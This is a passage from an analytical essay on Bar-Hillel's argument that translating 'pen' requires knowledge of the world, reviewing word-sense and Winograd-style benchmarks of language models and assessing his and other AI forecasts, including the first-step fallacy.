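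*CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) is a more systematic test. It cites Bar-Hillel as an early advocate of the view that translation takes common sense. Its translation items include He and colleagues' Chinese sentences and Winograd-style English sentences with German, French and Russian translations, one right and one wrong. The model has to say whether a given translation is valid. Across translation and five other tasks, the best of 13 systems, which included GPT-4, scored about 18% below people on single items. The gap grew to about 37% when a system had to judge every version of an item correctly, so the best system often judged one version correctly and another incorrectly.

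GPT-4o did much better on a different paired test two years later. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee and Popescu-Belis, 2025), some buildings will soon be finished, and "they" will be full of new residents. "They" must be *ils* if the French translation of the first sentence uses *bâtiments*, and *elles* if it uses *résidences*. GPT-4o chose the right translation 97% of the time when the prompt set out the reasoning in steps, and between 88% and 92% otherwise. A purpose-built system scored 72% in 2018. But the model is given the French noun, and "they" can hardly refer to anything except the buildings, so the test mostly measures grammatical agreement across sentences. The results show that the habit of always writing *ils* can be corrected, but they are little evidence of knowledge of the world.

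### Word senses in 2026

The best recent evidence concerns word senses, Bar-Hillel's original subject. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 ambiguous words in English texts. They gave each model the word in context and a list of its senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and had it pick one. GPT-5.5 got 95.6% right, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, scores too close to rank. Always picking the most common sense gets 61.6% right.

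Part of the improvement over earlier results comes from a better answer key. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review 363 items on which versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing key. The reviewers could not see which answer was the model's. They changed 211 answers and removed 56 items, which raised GPT-5.5's score from 91.8% to 95.6%. Choosing items this way favours GPT-5.5, because nobody checked the items on which it agreed with the key. But the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items had been chosen, rose almost as much.

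The lexicographers often disagreed too. All three chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 items, and for 29 they chose three different ones. WordNet draws very fine distinctions, for example between "study" as an investigation and "study" as the report that describes it. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the three best models scored between 98.6% and 98.7%. On the hardest items, the best models scored below the experts when the fine senses were used, but with merged senses the gap was no longer statistically detectable. A writing pen and a playpen are very different things, so the scores for merged senses are the better guide to Bar-Hillel's problem.

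A translation program does not get a list of senses, however. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six older open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Where the senses were broad, giving the models a list of senses raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0%. Many of the apparent errors were again disagreements about where one sense ends and another begins. Philippov and colleagues' items are also not in contrasting pairs, and in ordinary text the nearby words often indicate the sense. Philippov and colleagues' results show that current models very rarely mistake one broad sense for another when given the options, which is good news for translation, but they do not show how the models choose.

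### The case that right answers show knowledge

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that a machine could pass their test only by thinking. They started from Alan Turing's view that people should be prepared to say a machine thinks if it does what would take thought in a person. No property of the words "feared" and "advocated" could plausibly lead a program to switch its answer from the councillors to the demonstrators. They wrote that for human readers, "using what we know is the only explanation that makes sense".

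The same reasoning applies to the pen. Someone who knows that a playpen is bigger than a toy box can use that fact to understand new sentences, whatever their wording, and will give a different answer if the sizes change. People credit one another with knowledge on this evidence alone. If a machine does equally well on many new pairs, it is hard to say what more it would need in order to know the sizes.

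Davis and Morgenstern later gave up the assumption that a machine must have common sense to resolve pronouns just because people use common sense to do so. Writing with Kocijan and colleagues, they called it a mistake.

This retreat makes it hard to defend the whole of Bar-Hillel's argument. If machines can reliably choose the right sense without world knowledge, his first claim, that the choice requires such knowledge, is false. If their success shows that they have the knowledge, his third claim, that nobody can give it to them, is false. Both claims can be true only if machines do not choose reliably, so the objections that matter most to his argument are those that predict failure on new cases.

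### The case against

One such objection is that models have memorised the famous examples. Levesque and colleagues called their schemas "Google-proof" on the assumption that nobody had put the answers on the Web. Articles on AI have since cited the trophy sentence hundreds of times, and writers on translation have repeated the story of little John for over sixty years, usually with the explanation, so a model that gets either one right may be reproducing what it was trained on.

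Even so, GPT-4 mistranslated the story of little John when Michael Farrell, a translator who teaches at IULM University in Milan, asked for it in Italian. It translated "pen" as *penna* (a writing pen), while Google Translate and DeepL used *recinto* (an enclosure such as a sheep pen). In *You, human* (2024), Farrell denies that these two programs had acquired any sense of size. He objects that the story is ambiguous even for a human translator, since John may live on a farm and have found his toy box among the sheep.

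Farrell is right that size does not settle the choice between a playpen and a sheep pen, and that Bar-Hillel hid this by allowing only two senses. But a translator still needs facts about size to rule out *penna*, because a toy box is too big for a writing pen in any setting, while *recinto* is at least a possible reading. The words "toy" and "box" might have led the two programs to *recinto*, so Farrell's trial cannot show whether the programs used facts about size.

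Others object that a model only associates words. The commentator Freddie deBoer, in *ChatGPT and Winograd's Dilemma*, accepts that ChatGPT passes Winograd's test but holds that it has no theory of the world from which to reason. The example of the secretary and the doctor shows that associations can produce right answers for bad reasons, but it does not establish the general objection. If a model has learned the sizes of things from text, calling what it has stored "associations" does not show that they work any worse than a person's knowledge. The objection has force where a model's answers follow common word associations even when the facts contradict them.

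A more radical objection is that text alone cannot supply meaning. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a brilliant octopus that listens in on two people's messages. It learns the patterns well enough to pass for one of them, but it has never encountered the things they write about, so it will eventually get a message it cannot answer convincingly. Defenders of Bar-Hillel can apply this objection to every method of machine translation. Hand-written rules cover only what their authors foresaw, so a rule that containers never go inside writing pens would handle the toy box but fail on a pen refill. Statistical and neural systems learn only from text. On this view, none of these programs knows anything about boxes or pens, and people should not trust them to translate unsupervised.

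The octopus argument is most persuasive for experiences that people seldom describe. It is weaker for sizes, because ordinary writing gives many clues to them. Human translators also rely on facts they have only read. Bar-Hillel expected an expert to interpret "slow neutrons and protons" correctly, though nobody has handled a neutron. Tests can check the objection if it predicts mistakes, but if it would apply even to a machine that made none, it concerns the meaning of the word "knowledge" rather than whether the translation is right.

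### Evidence that would separate the two

Unpublished pairs would rule out memorised answers if a model had to get both sentences right to score. Testers should also reword each pair and swap the nouns, as Davis did with the names. These changes should greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that relies on familiar wording, but not of one that uses the facts.

Stories with unusual sizes would be more revealing. Suppose little John's toy box comes from a doll's house, is no bigger than a grain of rice, and turns up when he unscrews the pen. "Little", "toy" and "box" still suggest a playpen, but now only the writing pen makes sense. "The refill was in the pen" and "The refill factory was in the pen" would be a poor pair, because the second is absurd with either sense of "pen". A good test needs two natural stories that share nearly all their words but differ in a stated size. If a model translated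 "pen" in the sense that fit the size each time, word association would be a poor explanation.

Testers could also check whether a model uses the same fact in other tasks. A model that translates "pen" correctly should be able to identify the larger object and plan how to pack the two. Kocijan and colleagues recommend broader tasks like these, such as answering open questions about a long document, although such tasks are harder to mark.

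If researchers found the numbers inside the model that represent the box's size, they could change them to make the box tiny. A model that relied on size should then translate "pen" as a writing pen instead of a playpen. If the translation stayed the same, it must have depended on something other than size.

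## The argument in disputes about AI forecasts

Bar-Hillel's argument was also a forecast, and people who disagree about the future of AI can draw opposite lessons from it. Sceptics can point out that he saw through the optimism of the 1950s when many of his colleagues did not. Optimists can answer that machines have since done something he declared impossible. Both are right, because he made several forecasts between 1953 and 1962, and their outcomes were very different.

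| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | No accurate, fully automatic translation in the near future | Right |
| 1953 | It would take trillions of bits of storage, machines that learn, or both | Close to what happened |
| 1953 | "Substantial achievements" in machine translation within ten years | Mostly wrong |
| 1960 | Commercial centres combining machines and post-editors have a serious chance within a few years | Still commercially unproven in 1962 |
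| 1960 | Smooth output will hide mistakes from readers | Right |
| 1960 | FAHQT is unattainable "altogether" | Wrong for some language pairs by 2024 |
| 1962 | Translation by learning machines is "still-born" | Wrong |

Bar-Hillel's best forecast came seven years before his argument about the pen. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that accurate translation without human help would require trillions of bits of storage, programs that became more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two. He thought a German–English dictionary, by comparison, would take hundreds of millions of bits. The larger figure fits modern systems surprisingly well. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. The match is partly luck, because he did not explain how he arrived at the figure, but he was right about learning. He also expected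 the machine would have to "resemble a human being in versatility" much more than foreseeable machines did, and the best system in the WMT tests of 2025 was a general-purpose language model.

In 1962 Bar-Hillel gave up the part about learning, mainly because computers lack a child's inborn faculty of language. When he called translation by learning machines "still-born", he ruled out the approach behind every system that has since matched human translators. He thought several existing machines, including the perceptron, were too primitive to count as evidence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks.

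Bar-Hillel's pessimistic forecasts about the near future were fairly accurate. In 1960 he offered to find printed Russian sentences that any program proposed in the next few years would turn into gibberish or, worse, into something meaningful but wrong. By 1966 American government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and a committee reporting through the National Academy of Sciences found no useful results and no prospect of any. His hopeful forecasts were less accurate. In 1962 he conceded that nobody had yet shown that any machine aid for translators was economic, including the partnership between machine and human post-editor that he had recommended for a decade.

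Bar-Hillel's warning about fluent errors has held up better than the advice he attached to it. He feared that good grammar would give poor translations a "misleading and soothing disguise", and that readers might act on a mistake they could not see. Large language models have since made fluent mistakes of this kind. He advised leaving doubtful choices to a person instead of settling them by frequency, and statistical and neural translators do roughly the opposite. Following his advice would have protected readers in 1960, but it would also have made it harder for the field to find the methods that eventually worked.

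### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel also gave sceptics an argument that applies to AI in general. The "first-step fallacy" is the mistake of treating early success on easy cases as evidence that the remaining problems can be solved. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent early critic of AI, did much to spread the idea. Both Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, and Mitchell credit Bar-Hillel with the term.

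The attribution to Bar-Hillel is sound for the idea but a little less certain for the name. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) credits him with the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" but doesn't say where he used it. The book also quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel criticised a meeting of AI researchers held in June 1966. He complained that people who get a computer to do something new, however badly, believe that only technical work remains. He thought the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little was much smaller than the next step, to doing it well. In the quoted passage, he calls the researchers' belief "fallacious thinking" but doesn't give the fallacy a name.

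In 1960 Bar-Hillel wrote that machine translation researchers had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones", and he expressed the same idea in numbers with his "80% fallacy". Dreyfus treated the history of machine translation as the pattern for AI as a whole, in which early success on simple tasks leads to great expectations and then to diminishing returns.

Dreyfus also made the idea stronger. He thought Bar-Hillel "too generous" in supposing that researchers had only underestimated the distance to their goal. He argued that they couldn't call something even an easy first step without a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. Otherwise, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. (In Mitchell's version, which she credits to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, the climber is a monkey.) By 2012 Dreyfus was arguing that there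 was no reason to think AI was possible at all.

These are different claims, and the history of machine translation supports Bar-Hillel's better. Some researchers in the 1950s thought a working system was imminent, but about seventy years passed between the first conference on machine translation and the tests in which machines outranked human translators. Dreyfus was right that the early methods led nowhere near the goal, since nobody built a large language model by adding more rules to a mechanical dictionary. But a different method can still reach the goal, and Dreyfus's own comparison with alchemy allows for this. He noted that people eventually made gold from lead, after they gave up the alchemists' methods and studied the atomic nucleus.

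Mitchell applies the fallacy to more recent announcements. Journalists and companies described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence, and she objects that success at a narrow task does not show progress towards it. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense. Yet the same paper lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. By 1960 Bar-Hillel had concluded that nobody, human or machine, could translate well without knowledge of the world. Mitchell can reconcile these claims by saying that machines learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give right answers for the wrong reasons. That was a reasonable explanation of the programs Davis tested in 2020, but it becomes harder to defend as models do well on more varied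 tests.

Others cite the pen example directly. In 2020 the mathematician Jonathan Tennenbaum quoted the story of little John at length in Asia Times, in a series on the stupidity of artificial intelligence. He called what AI had achieved with language "a useful form of cheating" and said it would be folly to use Google Translate in diplomatic negotiations. The advice about diplomacy was sensible, but Tennenbaum doesn't report trying the story on a translation program, which was the obvious way to check a sixty-year-old claim about every "imaginable" program. He also says that Bar-Hillel foresaw the "AI winter", the collapse of funding that Tennenbaum dates from 1966. In the passage he quotes, Bar-Hillel accuses researchers of misleading themselves and their sponsors, but does not predict that the sponsors would withdraw.

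### The opposite lesson

Bar-Hillel's argument can also serve as a warning to sceptics. He was right that no program in 1960 had the necessary knowledge, but he was wrong to draw a conclusion from this about all programs. To justify that conclusion, he would have had to know every way a machine might acquire knowledge, and he had considered only dictionaries, hand-written rules and encyclopedias, and later a few learning machines.

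It would have been very hard for Bar-Hillel to make a better forecast. Mitchell attributes the success of deep learning to huge collections of data from the Web, fast parallel chips and improved training methods, none of which existed in 1960. The text alone would have cost too much. Bar-Hillel estimated that typing Russian into a computer-readable form might cost half a cent a word. At that price, a billion words would have cost $5 million, more than the whole world spent on machine translation research in 1958, and language models learn from many billions of words. People later put that much text into computers for reasons unrelated to translation, which an expert on translation had no special ability to foresee.

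Dreyfus took a similar step in 1972, when he called the human way of being in the world "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". The words "presently conceivable" undercut "in principle", because techniques that nobody can yet conceive may still work. In a note to the same book, he conceded that a sufficiently complex neural network might be able to learn. But he left the people working on such networks out of his survey because they had "produced no interesting results".

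A remark by Davis shows how badly current failures can mislead even a careful observer. In 2016 Davis wrote that the Romance languages might abandon gender, or English might drive every other language out of existence, before AI could resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas. Davis was raising a possibility, probably half in jest, and not making a forecast, but the remark conveys how distant the goal looked to someone who knew the subject well. A little over three years later, a language model came close to people's scores on the English schemas. Dedicated translation programs were still failing the French versions at the time, so anyone who watched only those programs would have missed the change.

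The lesson does not extend to every claim of impossibility. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that such claims are predictions too, because they rule out certain futures. Their example is the conservation of energy, which implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. That prediction is trustworthy because the law applies to machines of any design, whereas Bar-Hillel had no comparable law about computers and knowledge.

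Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the testable part of a sweeping claim. For example, they reduce the philosopher John Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem makes AI impossible to the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program can choose the right sense of "pen" can likewise be reduced to the prediction that choices depending on facts about the world will be among the last that translation programs get right. This prediction did well. As late as 2020, neural translators that produced fluent sentences did little better than guessing on the ambiguous Chinese words that He and colleagues tested.

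### What a single forecast can show

Events in late 2026 give some support to each lesson. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that he knew of "no more striking example" of a failed promise than one made by Herbert Gelernter, whose program had proved theorems in geometry. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They were not, and Dreyfus was right that Gelernter's program would not soon do so. But in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count that djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

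Proofs of this kind do not show that AI can do other intellectual work equally well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard. Bar-Hillel would have warned against concluding that four-fifths of the work was done. Concluding from the shortfall that AI cannot do the rest would be just as rash, since the test covered only models available in autumn 2026.

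What we can conclude from a failed forecast depends on its exact claim. A claim that no program can ever do something is false as soon as one program does it. That does not make every reason for the claim wrong, and translation may still require knowledge of the world even though machines can translate well. The failure also does not refute the next claim of impossibility, which may rest on better grounds.

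A forecast's apparent success can also mislead. Bar-Hillel set no date for his claim that FAHQT was unattainable "altogether", so events could refute it but never confirm it. By 1990 it had seemed correct for thirty years. His near-term forecasts were a fairer test. They show that he understood the methods of his day better than many of the people using them, but that is weak evidence about his judgement of methods nobody had yet invented.

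One man's record is also weak evidence about whether sceptics or optimists are generally more reliable. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do, which was as wrong as Bar-Hillel's "still-born". Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss Bar-Hillel, but they compare Dreyfus with the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began. They write that the scientists should have been the better forecasters by every reasonable measure, but that Dreyfus did better. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined a larger sample of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts', or from earlier predictions that had already failed.
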